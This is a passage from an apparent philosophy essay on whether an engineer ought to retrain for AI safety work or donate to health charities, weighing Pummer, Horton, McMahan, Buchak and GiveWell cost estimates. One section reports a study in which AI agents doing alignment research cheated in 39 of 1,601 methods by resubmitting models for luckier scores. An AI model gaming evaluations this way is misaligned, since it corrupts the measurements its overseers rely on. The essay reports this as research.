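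Personal sacrifice cannot explain this permission, since medicine is better for you. A preference for music is not enough on its own either. If you can save a stranger by pressing a button, you must press it, even if you would prefer not to. Pummer argues that you have a permitting reason based on autonomy whenever your options differ in their valuable features, such as creativity or wealth. This reason is stronger the more the options differ and the more you favour what is distinctive about the one you choose. Forty years of music would differ greatly from forty years of medicine. But suppose two careers differ for you only in whether you wear red-tinted or green-tinted glasses, you don't care which you wear, and only the green-tinted career saves lives. You must then take that career, although the choice affects decades of your life.

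On this view, the engineer has a strong permission to go on designing bridges. A programmer who tests software for an advertising firm, and who could test AI systems for safety nearby at the same pay, has hardly any permission to stay in that job. So some people, those whose lives would change least, may well have a duty to change jobs.

Pummer accepts some surprising consequences. Suppose you are driving to an interview that would start your career in music, and you can save a stranger's life by donating one dollar, but only if you slow down and miss the interview. If you miss it, you will go into medicine instead, which would be better for you. You will never have another chance to help anyone. Pummer thinks you may drive on. He thinks a bus driver may not do the same for the sake of a passenger's interview, because the permission is mainly about shaping your own life. Many people would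 save the stranger, and would think badly of someone who didn't. If they are right, the permission is weaker than Pummer believes. Pummer also does not say how many lives would outweigh it. If a musician could end a deadly pandemic only by retraining as a doctor, preferring music would not justify refusing.

The latitude of imperfect duties seems to give the engineer even more freedom. If beneficence leaves open how to help, someone who gives away 10,000 dollars a year may already be doing enough. Some philosophers go further and hold that, outside nearby emergencies, we have no requiring reason to help any particular stranger, only a duty to help often enough. Pummer replies with the case of someone drowning thousands of miles away, whom you can save by pressing a button that puts a life buoy within reach. You would surely have to press it, even if that meant a significant sacrifice. So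 we have a requiring reason to help distant strangers too, and anyone who declines needs a permitting reason strong enough to counter it.

If the engineer is bored with bridges and stays out of habit, latitude allows it, but she can hardly claim to be choosing what she values. Even if she loves bridges, being allowed to design them doesn't mean she is allowed to keep the 10,000 dollars a year.

### Work that somebody has to do

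A society cannot guarantee medical care unless some people become doctors and nurses. Writers on productive justice ask who has to do such work. *Productive Justice* (Berkey 2026) describes an example from G. A. Cohen, in which a woman could be a doctor or a gardener at the same ordinary salary. She would prefer gardening, but as a doctor she would greatly help people who are badly off, and she would enjoy her job more than most people enjoy theirs. Cohen thought she would be wrong to refuse, or to hold out for more than double the pay, but that the state may not force her.

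Cohen's gardener closely resembles Pummer's musician, but the two philosophers reach opposite conclusions. Cohen was defending the strongly egalitarian view that justice requires people to be equally well off, so Pummer could reject Cohen's conclusion by rejecting that view.

Lucas Stanczyk reaches a similar problem from a more modest starting point. As Berkey explains it, the following claims are all attractive but cannot all be true:

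- Nobody acts unjustly by choosing one legal occupation over another.
- The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as in military conscription.
- Justice requires a society to provide more than basic liberties, including basic medical care.

Suppose no doctor wants to work in a poor region. If no doctor has to go there and the state may not send one, nobody has failed in a duty of justice, and it is hard to see how the lack of care can be an injustice. Stanczyk would relax the ban on assigning jobs so that the state may make the doctors it trains serve for a time where people need them, and may sometimes stop them from emigrating.

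Berkey objects that compulsory service might not work. A country that needs 1,000 new doctors a year might find that only 800 people apply for training once service becomes compulsory. The state could then fill the gap only by conscripting people into medical school. Berkey thinks it is better to accept that individuals can have a duty to do necessary work voluntarily. It would be odd if the state could force you to become a doctor but you had no duty to volunteer.

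The same argument could apply to AI safety, because protection from a catastrophe is at least as basic as medical care, but only if the work would otherwise go undone. Stanczyk doubts that higher pay can solve the problem for medicine, mainly because poor countries cannot match the salaries doctors can earn abroad. But the leading AI companies can afford to pay for safety work, and they are creating the danger. If too few people do the work because the companies will not fund enough jobs, the companies should fund more before an engineer is required to change career.

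Productive justice also concerns fair shares, which tend to be small. In *Reciprocity, Burden-Sharing, and the Individual Duty of Productive Justice*, Furendal (2025) argues that everyone must make an equally good effort, relative to their ability, to supply the labour that a just society needs. The engineer can reply that society needs bridges too. Suppose also that AI safety needs 10,000 workers at any one time for 40 years, and that a million people could do the work. An equal share would take each of them less than five months. That is too short to train as a researcher and do useful work, so a few people will have to do far more than their share. The fair way to find them is to ask for volunteers and pay them well. The case for requiring a particular person to give up her career becomes strong only if that fails, or if hardly anyone else could do the job.

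### The next candidate

The estimate of 800 expected lives for the engineer assumes that her job would otherwise stay empty. MacAskill explains why this matters with the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so by taking it she adds only one life a week. MacAskill compares this with a job that pays her 150,000 dollars a year, of which she would give away two thirds. Someone else would have taken that job too, but would probably have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened without her.

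The next candidate does not disappear after failing to get the job, however. What the engineer adds by taking a post in AI safety is

her effect in the post − the next candidate's effect in it + the effect of what that person does instead.

Suppose the next candidate would have saved 720 expected lives. If that person now leaves the field and does nothing else about AI risk, the engineer adds 80 lives, as many as she would have saved by staying where she was and giving. If they take another safety post that would have stayed empty, and save 400 expected lives there, she adds 480. If somebody else would have filled that second post, her impact also depends on what that person does instead, and so on. When employers cannot find enough good people, this chain soon ends at an empty post, and an extra worker adds almost everything they do. When there are many good applicants for each job, it ends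 with a good applicant doing no safety work, so the extra worker adds less. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medal winner who left mathematics for AI safety, would be much harder to replace than an average newcomer.

The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the two options to save the same expected number of lives. Any further change in the same direction makes it better to stay and give.

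| Assumption | In the example | For a tie |
|---|---|---|
| How much the career cuts the risk | one in 10 million | one in 100 million |
| How well the next candidate would do, before leaving the field | nobody else would do it | 90% as well |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 8 billion | 800 million |
| Yearly gift if she stays | 10,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Cost of saving a life through the charity | 5,000 dollars | 500 dollars |

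Smaller changes can together give the same result. If the career cuts the risk by one in 20 million and the next candidate would do 80% as well, the engineer again adds only 80 expected lives. Nobody can estimate one person's effect on AI risk to within a factor of two, and probably not even to within a factor of ten, so she cannot be confident that the original ranking is right.

Retraining could save more people in expectation even if she will probably fail. Suppose she retrains for four years and gives nothing during that time. If nobody hires her, she returns to engineering and gives for the remaining 36 years, saving 72 people instead of 80. She is risking eight lives for a chance of saving 800, so retraining would save more people in expectation if her probability of success were just above 1%. Failure matters more for its effect on her, because she would lose four years' pay and perhaps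 much of her confidence.

A stronger objection to changing career is that she could give her money to AI safety work instead. At the rate assumed for the donor, one in a billion for every 5,000 dollars, 400,000 dollars would save 640 expected lives. The career would be better only if the next candidate would do less than 20% as well as she would. MacAskill adds, in favor of giving, that a donor who learns that another project is better can switch at once, while a researcher may have to retrain. But donations achieve nothing unless somebody good is willing to do the work they pay for, so giving cannot be the right choice for everyone.

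### Competing with AI researchers

The next candidate may also be an AI system. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a test of AI agents on alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems behave as their developers intend. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models to show less of ten faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

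An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, so a team of five agents working for 6.4 hours costs about 130 dollars, plus the cost of the computing power to train the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs 1,200 dollars.

The contest favoured the agents in some ways. They could revise a method after seeing its score, and each result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the people could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison for this reason. They also tested only faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and agents cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Somebody has to decide what to measure and make sure that the agents measure it honestly, although in this study another AI system did most of the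 checking.

If the engineer planned to spend her career inventing training methods for known faults, AI agents may well be doing most of that work before she finishes retraining. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to bring an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If agents made her redundant after four years of a forty-year career, and she did the same amount of good each year, she would save 80 lives in expectation instead of 800, though she could then go back to engineering and start giving again.

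We can learn much less from the study about someone who would work on regulation, or on dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Cheap agents could even make such people more valuable, since one person who designs a good test can set hundreds of agents to work on it. Cheap agents also make money more useful, since a donor could buy 2,500 hours of an agent's time for 10,000 dollars, not counting the cost of computing power for its experiments.

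A duty to retrain for years would be hard to defend with estimates this uncertain. But an engineer with relevant skills could apply for one post, or spend a few weekends on a small project, and find out whether employers think she is much better than the next candidate. That requires so little of her that she may well have a duty to do it, even if she is free to turn the job down.

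## If you help, must you help where it does most good?

Pummer argues in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that a donor who is free to keep 5,000 dollars is not necessarily free to give it to any charity they like. Pummer has raised the opposite view with at least 300 people and estimates that about half found it plausible. The argument against it uses a case in which one stranger is stuck on a railway track and a hundred are stuck on another, twenty feet away, with a runaway train heading down each. You can stop either train by putting your arm in front of it, but you cannot reach both tracks in time. Losing an arm is a large enough sacrifice to excuse you from saving anybody. But if you are going to lose the arm anyway, it seems wrong to save the one stranger and leave the hundred to die.

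The case suggests a conditional duty of effectiveness, a duty to help in the more effective way if one helps at all, even where not helping is permitted. Such a duty would be useful to anyone raising money for AI safety work because it avoids the dispute over how much people must give. Under this duty, the donor may keep the money, but if they give it away and AI safety work does eight times as much good as the health charity, they must give it to AI safety work.

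### Two children and a collapsing building

Joe Horton found a puzzle in judgements of this kind, which he set out in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing. You can hold open a small gap until one child gets out, which will crush both your arms. Or you can reach a little higher and hold open a bigger gap, so that both children get out, and you will again lose both arms. Two judgements seem right:

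1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is too much to ask.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other requires no further sacrifice.

Now suppose you dislike one of the children. You are willing to save the other, but you are not going to save both. Horton connects the two judgements with a bridging principle: if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. This sounds obvious. If you may say something nice or keep quiet, but may not say something nasty, then you ought to keep quiet rather than say something nasty. In the building, however, the principle leads to a third claim:

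3. You ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

That is very hard to accept, since a child whom you were willing to save would die.

The same thing happens with the donor. Suppose it is permissible for them to keep the money, but wrong to give it to the health charity when AI safety work does much more good for the same price. By the bridging principle, they ought to keep the money rather than pay for the patient's treatment. A fundraiser who convinced people of the conditional duty could therefore give them a reason to donate nothing.

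### Which claim to give up

Horton gives up the first judgement, but only for people who are willing to make the sacrifice. Someone who is unwilling to save either child is still permitted to do nothing. But if you would lose your arms to save one child, you can hardly use that loss to justify leaving the other. So you ought to save both, and if you won't, you should do the next best thing and save one.

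Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, But If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out that on this view nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of beneficence, because anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, and that willingness made it a duty. The view also has a strange implication about two people who each let a child die to keep their arms. The first was torn, quite willing to lose their arms and just as willing to let the child die, while the second never considered helping. On this view, only the first acted wrongly. Edward, in *Farewell to arms?*, adds the example of a famous former wrestler who becomes willing only because people keep saying he can't let down his fans, and it is doubtful that such nagging can create a duty to lose one's arms.

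Pummer prefers to give up the bridging principle, and uses this case to show why. One button will save a hundred children, and another will save the same hundred and also a different child's foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. Surely you may press neither, and surely it is wrong to press the first and let a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet the bridging principle implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

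Pummer proposes conditional permissions instead. You ought to save both children in the building or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. With three children, you ought to save all three or none, but if you aren't going to save all three, you may save two or none, and if you aren't going to save two either, you may save one or none. A conditional permission doesn't make the act right. Similarly, someone who is going to commit a murder ought at least to do it gently, but the murder is still wrong.

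So a person who gives up their arms for one child has acted wrongly, while a bystander who kept theirs has not. Many readers will find this hard to accept, even if nobody tells the rescuer to stay outside. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, explains why it seems odd. We tend to picture acts on a single scale from worst to best, with permissible acts above some point and wrong ones below it, so any wrong act is worse than any permissible one. But if a sacrifice can excuse you from helping without making it better not to help, one scale is not enough. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, also by Muñoz, illustrates this with numbers.

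| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An act is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for the act. Doing nothing is permissible because its total is 11, more than the 10 for saving both children. Saving one is wrong because its total is only 5, even though the reasons for saving one are stronger than the reasons for doing nothing. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, but it doesn't justify saving one child instead of two, since you lose your arms either way.

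Muñoz finds the same structure in exploitation. A stranger needs 1,000 dollars for treatment to save his eyesight, and you offer it in return for 100 sixteen-hour days in your sweatshop. The offer seems wrong, and it seems permissible to keep your money, but the stranger would rather have the deal than go blind. Horton, who also devised this example, would solve it differently, because he thinks you may not keep the money when you could offer the stranger a kinder deal and still break even. Muñoz replies that the puzzle returns if you can't break even.

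The idea that wrong acts are always worse than permissible ones seems worth giving up to avoid the third claim. Giving it up also lets the donor accept the conditional duty without concluding that the patient should go untreated.

### Paying before or after you choose

In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) is sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that urges people to give where their money does most good. But he doubts that donors have a duty to do so when they are permitted to give nothing. He discusses Leona Helmsley, the American hotel owner who left an estate of at least 3 billion dollars, most of it to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. The trust's mission had earlier included medical care for poor people, but she deleted that purpose. McMahan thinks that most of the money was not morally hers to dispose of, so the question is what she could permissibly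 do with the rest.

He compares her with a rescuer in Shelly Kagan's example who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, can carry only one, and comes out with the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, because once she was inside she had already taken the risk and could have saved the child at no further risk. He then changes the example so that the child is in a different part of the building, near another entrance, and there is no time to go in twice. Now she has to choose before taking any risk. If she goes in for the bird, at no point can she save the child without further risk. Donors are in this second situation, since they part with the money only when they give it to a particular charity.

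McMahan finds it counterintuitive that she may choose the bird's entrance, but thinks we lack an explanation of why she may not. Pummer's train case suggests that the order matters less than McMahan thinks. You choose a track and lose your arm in the same act, so there is no moment at which you could save the hundred strangers without further sacrifice, and it still seems wrong to save the one. Suppose also that you can rescue someone in either of two equally effective ways, both requiring so great a sacrifice that you may refuse, but one of them injures the person you are rescuing. Because you choose before you make the sacrifice, McMahan's argument suggests that you may choose the way that injures them, a consequence he himself calls unappealing.

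McMahan's answer to Horton's puzzle is easiest to accept when you can free the children one at a time. Saving the first is permissible because you can still save the second, and you act wrongly only if you then stop. For cases where a single act settles who lives, McMahan suggests that an act might be wrong without being impermissible. His example is a racist who would suffer greatly by saving a white stranger and could also save a black stranger without suffering any more, but refuses to. The racist ought to save both, but McMahan cannot believe that, if he won't, he must let the white stranger die. McMahan is not confident that this new category of acts is coherent, and Pummer's conditional permission gives the same verdict without it.

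### The conditions for charity

Pummer holds that, in charitable giving, it is wrong to do much less good when you could do more at no greater sacrifice and all other things are equal. He counts any loss to your welfare, projects, personal concerns or relationships as a sacrifice. A donor whose brother died of malaria may therefore lose something by giving to a different cause, and Pummer allows that such a loss can justify supporting a cause that does slightly less good.

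A mild preference doesn't justify helping where it does less good. Suppose, in a variation on the trains, that you would lose an arm if you saved the one stranger, and lose an arm and get a mild sore throat if you saved the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. Helmsley's fondness for dogs could excuse helping them instead of saving people only if it mattered much more to her than avoiding a sore throat does to most people. A donor can also divide their money, so someone who feels strongly about one disease might be entitled to give part of their donations to fighting it, but that doesn't excuse giving all of them.

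The duty is clearest when the charities share a cause. In an example Pummer cites, $40,000 will either train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery for 2,000 people in Africa blinded by trachoma. A donor who simply cares about blindness has no special tie to the guide dog. The benefits are also easy to compare, which is not true of every pair of charities. Pummer grants that there may be no single best charity, only a group of good ones that we cannot rank against each other. In that case, the donor may pick any of them. He assumes throughout that none of the charities does harm.

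Pummer doubts that people who accepted the duty would stop giving just because that is an easy way to avoid doing wrong. He adds that even if accepting the duty had bad effects, that wouldn't show the duty isn't real. He also suggests that it may be wrong to keep your money merely to avoid giving it badly, since you could avoid that by giving it well. This doesn't apply to keeping money because you need it.

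Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, argue from rescue cases to a similar duty for donors. Brian Berkey is one of two critics who think they move too quickly. He argues in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* that the duty applies to only a narrow range of real choices between charities, and that its supporters therefore also need to defend some duty to give. The case of Helmsley's dogs shows how the duty could apply so narrowly, because people who give to a less effective charity often care about it for reasons of their own.

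The other critic, Sinclair (2018), argues in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* that the inference from rescue to charity fails and depends on a "half-hearted" non-consequentialism. A half-hearted non-consequentialist presumes that we must do as much good as possible unless the sacrifice excuses us. If two gifts cost the same, that excuse can't justify choosing the one that does less good. Sinclair thinks a thoroughgoing non-consequentialist doesn't make that presumption. On this view, what we owe depends on people's claims on us, and the conditional duty covers only our ways of meeting those claims, not every kind of optional good. This leaves the donor with something like Unruh's latitude.

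Pummer replies that it would be incredible if it were wrong to give up your arms to save a few nearby strangers instead of many, but permissible to give up your money to save a few distant strangers instead of many. This is convincing when both charities treat people who will otherwise die, because distance does little to weaken their claims to help. But we can't infer from it how strong a claim someone has to a one-in-a-billion improvement in their chance of survival.

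### Adding chance to the building

In all these cases the rescuer knows what each option will achieve. Pummer says in passing that we could replace "good" with "expected good" throughout the argument without loss. If so, the donor who prefers the health charity is making the same mistake as the person who saves one stranger from the train instead of a hundred. We can test this by changing Horton's building case a little at a time. In each row of the table, you will lose your arms whichever rescue you attempt, and you are still permitted not to help.

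| Sure option | Alternative | Expected lives saved by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Save one child | Save that child and another | 2 |
| Save one child | Save two other children | 2 |
| Save one child | A 1% chance of saving 200 other people | 2 |
| Save one child | A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people | 8 |

Choosing the sure option is plainly wrong in the first row, because it leaves a child to die and nobody is better off for it. In the second row, the first child would be better off, so there is some reason to choose it. Pummer considers a similar case with five children on the other side and thinks it is still wrong to save the one, though he concedes that this judgement is less intuitive. With only two on the other side, a follower of Taurek would toss a coin, but most people would probably say you should save the two.

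The judgement begins to fail in the third row. If you try to save the 200, there is a 99% chance that you will lose your arms and that both the child and the 200 will die. A rescuer who saves the child instead is not being perverse, even though the expected number of lives saved is the same as in the row above.

Part of the explanation may be that two expected lives are too few to make the alternative "much" better. If the chance of saving the 200 were 50%, the alternative would save a hundred lives in expectation, and it would be hard to defend choosing the one child. If the chance stayed at 1% but the building held 20,000 people, many of us would at least hesitate. So the duty doesn't disappear at any fixed probability. But the size of the gap can't explain the last row, where the alternative saves eight lives in expectation instead of two. Anyone guided by expected lives should be more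 sure that choosing the child is wrong in the last row than in the third. I suspect most people would be less sure, though our intuitions about chances measured in billionths may not be reliable.

The low probability does not do this by itself, because even a tiny chance of helping gives you a reason to act. Suppose that holding open the bigger gap would save the child for certain and, with no extra sacrifice, also give 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping death. Refusing would be as senseless as leaving the second child in Horton's building. The problem arises when taking that chance means letting a particular child die.

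Horton's explanation of the original case helps to show why. According to McMahan, Horton thinks we must be able to justify our acts to the people they affect. You could not justify leaving the second child, since saving her too would have required no further sacrifice. But you could tell any of the 200 people that you could have given them only a 1% chance, and that the child would otherwise certainly have died. You could give the same kind of justification to any of the 8 billion with far more confidence.

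It is more plausible that weaker claims can add up, as long as they are not too much weaker, than that the strongest single claim always wins. The second view would require you to save the child even if you could instead take a 99% chance of saving the 200, which is absurd. On the first view, a 99% chance counts in full, a one-in-a-billion chance may not count at all against a certain death, and whether a 1% chance counts is disputed.

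Another possible explanation is that we are partly worried about losing our arms and saving nobody. Suppose the 200 people's chances were independent, like the risks from the rare disease. Nobody's claim would be any stronger, but we would have an 87% chance of saving at least one person. If that makes the alternative more attractive, then this worry was part of our reluctance. Whether wanting to avoid that outcome can justify choosing the sure help is a question about attitudes to risk.

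### What the duty can establish about AI safety

The case for the conditional duty is strongest when a donor is choosing between AI safety projects. Suppose two groups each ask for 5,000 dollars. The first would use it to lower the probability of the catastrophe by one in a billion, and the second by one in 10 billion. If the donor picks the first group, no patient loses out, and all 8 billion people have a slightly better chance of survival than if the donor picks the second. Even someone who refuses to add up small claims can agree that a donor with no special tie to the second group should not choose it. In practice, donors will often be unable to tell which group is ten times better, and the duty extends only to what they can reasonably find out. But they can sometimes learn that a project already has all the money it can use.

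The choice between AI safety work and the health charity depends on how we compare the reasons for each. Muñoz's method makes this clear. The numbers below are illustrative, and we assume the donor has no special tie to either cause.

| | Keep the money | Health charity | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, if expected lives add up | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Reasons, if only the strongest single claim counts | 0 | 1 | one billionth |
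| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The donor may keep the money under either way of counting. If expected lives add up, giving to the health charity is wrong. If only the strongest claim counts, a donor who gives at all must pay for the patient's treatment. Rejecting the sum of eight expected lives therefore doesn't show that donors may choose either gift. To show that, someone would have to argue that the two gifts are too different to rank, or that the donor's own attachments make one a greater sacrifice than the other.

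To turn the conditional duty into a duty to prefer AI safety work, its supporters therefore need to show that tiny chances of surviving the same event add up, and that the total outweighs one almost certain death. They also need the estimate of the gift's effect to be roughly right. If $5,000 lowers the risk by less than one in 8 billion, the gift to AI safety work saves less than one life in expectation, and even a donor who adds up expected lives should choose the health charity. They would also have to defend Pummer's assumption that the charities do no harm, because some attempts to make AI safer could make it more dangerous. To answer Sinclair, they need to show that the people threatened by an AI catastrophe have a claim on this donor's help, or that beneficence favours the greater good even when nobody has such a claim.

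Even if they could show all of this, some donors would still refuse to spend 5,000 dollars on a one-in-a-billion chance but would pay for the patient's treatment. On Pummer's view, these donors would be wrong to choose the health charity, but nobody should tell them to keep the money instead.

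## Choosing sure help over a small chance of preventing disaster

A donor with 5,000 dollars might turn down the chance to save eight lives in expectation for several different reasons. They might dislike risk and want to be sure of achieving something, or dislike betting on a probability that nobody knows. They might not believe that 5,000 dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion. They might think that a sick child has a stronger claim to the money than anyone who would gain only a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved. Or they might want to help a place they love. People tend to mention these reasons together because they all seem to favour proven aid, but they support different conclusions, and dislike of risk may favour AI safety work.

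### Dislike of risk

In expected utility theory, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give unlikely improvements less weight than that. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates the idea with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems sensible.

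Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses a risk function r that turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better than the worst outcome has a weight of only 25%. The second reserve is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 species, and Sheila should choose the first.

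If we apply this to the number of lives the donor's own gift saves, even slight caution favours the health charity. Suppose r(p) = p^1.1. Sheila would hardly notice the difference, since a 50% chance would still have a weight of about 47%. But a chance of one in a billion would have a weight of only about one in 8 billion, so the gift to AI safety work would be worth one life, the same as the gift to the health charity, instead of eight. With r(p) = p², the AI safety gift would be worth less than a hundred-millionth of a life.

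### Insuring against the worst outcome

That calculation covers only what the donor achieves. A donor who cares about how things turn out, whoever is responsible, should apply the risk function to the state of the world, where the worst outcome is the catastrophe. Suppose it has a 10% chance of happening and would kill everyone. The gift raises the chance of the better outcome from 90% to 90.0000001%. With r(p) = p², this adds 1.8 billionths to the weight of that outcome, so the gift is worth 14.4 lives, while the one life saved by the health charity still counts as at most one. Cautious people buy fire insurance for much the same reason, although most of them never make a claim.

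Buchak reaches this conclusion about charities in general by comparing three kinds of programme. A steady programme, such as handing out bed nets, does a little good almost whatever happens. An insurance programme, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, makes a terrible event less likely. A lottery programme, such as an attempt to colonise Mars, makes a wonderful event more likely. In the table, the value is −100 if the terrible event happens, +100 if the wonderful one does, and 0 if neither does. Each event starts with a probability of 10%.

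| Programme | What it does | Gain in expected utility | Gain if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | adds 1.25 if neither event happens | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance | cuts the terrible event's chance to 9% | 1 | 1.81 |
| Lottery | raises the wonderful event's chance to 11% | 1 | 0.21 |

When the three programmes are equally good on average, no attitude to risk makes the steady one best. Cautious people prefer the insurance, and risk-lovers prefer the lottery. Buchak adds that applying this to real charities assumes that a nuclear war, for example, is far worse than the status quo, in which many people already die young. That comparison depends on adding up harms to different people.

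Pettigrew uses the same theory to reach a much more alarming conclusion. In his model, extinction is not the worst outcome, because humanity might survive for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. He gives this a probability of one in 10 million, and an equally long happy future one in 100,000. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion, which someone who maximises expected utility will welcome, since the happy future is a hundred times more probable. But suppose r(p) = p^1.5, which would make Sheila roughly indifferent between 35 species for certain and a 50% chance of 100. The weight of the happy future then falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future now counts for more, so a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity ranks above one that prevents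 extinction.

Pettigrew does not recommend giving to such a charity. He expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions that lead to this result, and takes no side. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that the case for such strong risk aversion is weak, and that even if we accepted it, we might do better to reduce the dangers of the future directly than to prevent a future altogether. That seems right about AI, since work that stops a dictator from using AI to take permanent control also reduces the risk of the miserable future. The result also depends on the huge number of people who might live over a billion years. If we count only people now alive, a catastrophe that kills them all is at least close to the worst outcome.

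### Whose caution counts

Pettigrew thinks donors who do not mind risk themselves should still be cautious on other people's behalf. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They all equally want to reach the summit and equally fear injury, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has to decide without asking them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Buchak's stricter principle is that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would.

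Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, takes the opposite view, that we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare when our choices affect other people. Neither view much supports a donor who wants to be sure of achieving something, since the climbers want to get home uninjured and do not care whose decision got them there.

The wish to make a difference oneself also has odd results when many people share it. Suppose each of a million donors can either save one person for certain or take a one in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000, and the chances are independent. If all the donors choose the certain option, they save a million people, whereas if they all gamble, they will almost certainly save about two million. Playing safe therefore saves about a million fewer people without making anyone safer.

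AI safety work is different, since even a million gifts of 5,000 dollars would probably save nobody. However, a group with the slight caution of r(p) = p^1.1 would value its one chance in 1,000 of saving everyone as much as saving about 4 million lives for certain, and the health charity would save only a million. A single donor with the same attitude to risk was indifferent between the two. Buchak argues that we therefore have to decide whether to think of giving as something we do individually or together. Someone who wants the most good done has little reason to treat their own 5,000 dollars as a separate project.

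### Dislike of unknown probabilities

Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. This is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. It differs from risk aversion because a bet on the first bag is just as likely to lose.

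Under one popular rule, α-maximin, an option's value is a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values that the evidence allows, with a weight of α on the highest and 1 − α on the lowest. Suppose the donor thinks that 5,000 dollars lowers the risk of catastrophe by between zero and two in a billion, so it saves between 0 and 16 lives in expectation. If α is a quarter, the gift is worth 4 lives, four times as much as giving to the health charity. The donor would prefer the health charity only if α were below one sixteenth.

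But at the pessimistic end of the range, the gift might increase the risk. If it could do anything from raising the risk by two in a billion to lowering it by four in a billion, the middle of the range would be the same as before, but the same donor would now value the gift at minus 4 lives and should not make it.

Ambiguity aversion is therefore a better reason than risk aversion to prefer proven aid. In Buchak's comparison, it can make the steady programme the best of the three, though someone who is also very cautious about risk may still choose the insurance. AI safety research that shows how dangerous AI systems are might still appeal to someone who dislikes unknown probabilities, because it would make some of those probabilities better known.

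### What the estimates rest on

The evidence for the best health charities is much stronger than anything available for AI safety work. GiveWell (2021), an American charity evaluator, estimates the average cost of saving a life through grants made from 2022 to 2024. Its figures, last updated in November 2025, are 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements, 4,000 for malaria medicine, 4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and 5,500 for bed nets. At those prices, 5,000 dollars saves between 0.9 and 1.4 lives. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence as exceptionally strong for three of the four programmes and very strong for vitamin A.

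The cost of saving a life varies widely around these averages. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for malaria medicine, one in the Nigerian state of Borno at about 3,500 dollars per life and one in Togo at 6,500. For vitamin A, GiveWell has given a range of 1,000 to 8,500 dollars. In September 2026 it still described its figures as "extremely rough" and warned against taking them literally. The next donation may also save fewer lives than the average one. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that so much new money will make each further grant less cost-effective, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can fund.

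Choosing the charity with the highest estimate also runs into what statisticians call the optimizer's curse. If all the estimates contain errors, the highest one is probably too high. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that the organization tries to correct for this by marking down results that look too good. For instance, it counts only 13% of the increase in adult income that one trial found from treating children for worms. Estimates for AI safety work are more prone to this problem because there are no trials to check them against.

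Even the best proven aid is not certain to save anyone. Malaria medicine costs about 7 dollars per child and 4,000 dollars per life saved, so roughly 570 children receive it for every death it prevents. A gift of 5,000 dollars pays for about 700 children. If their risks are independent, the gift has about a 70% chance of saving at least one of them, and a donor would have to give 20,000 dollars to be 99% sure of doing so. But even 70% is 700 million times the chance that the gift to AI safety work will prevent disaster.

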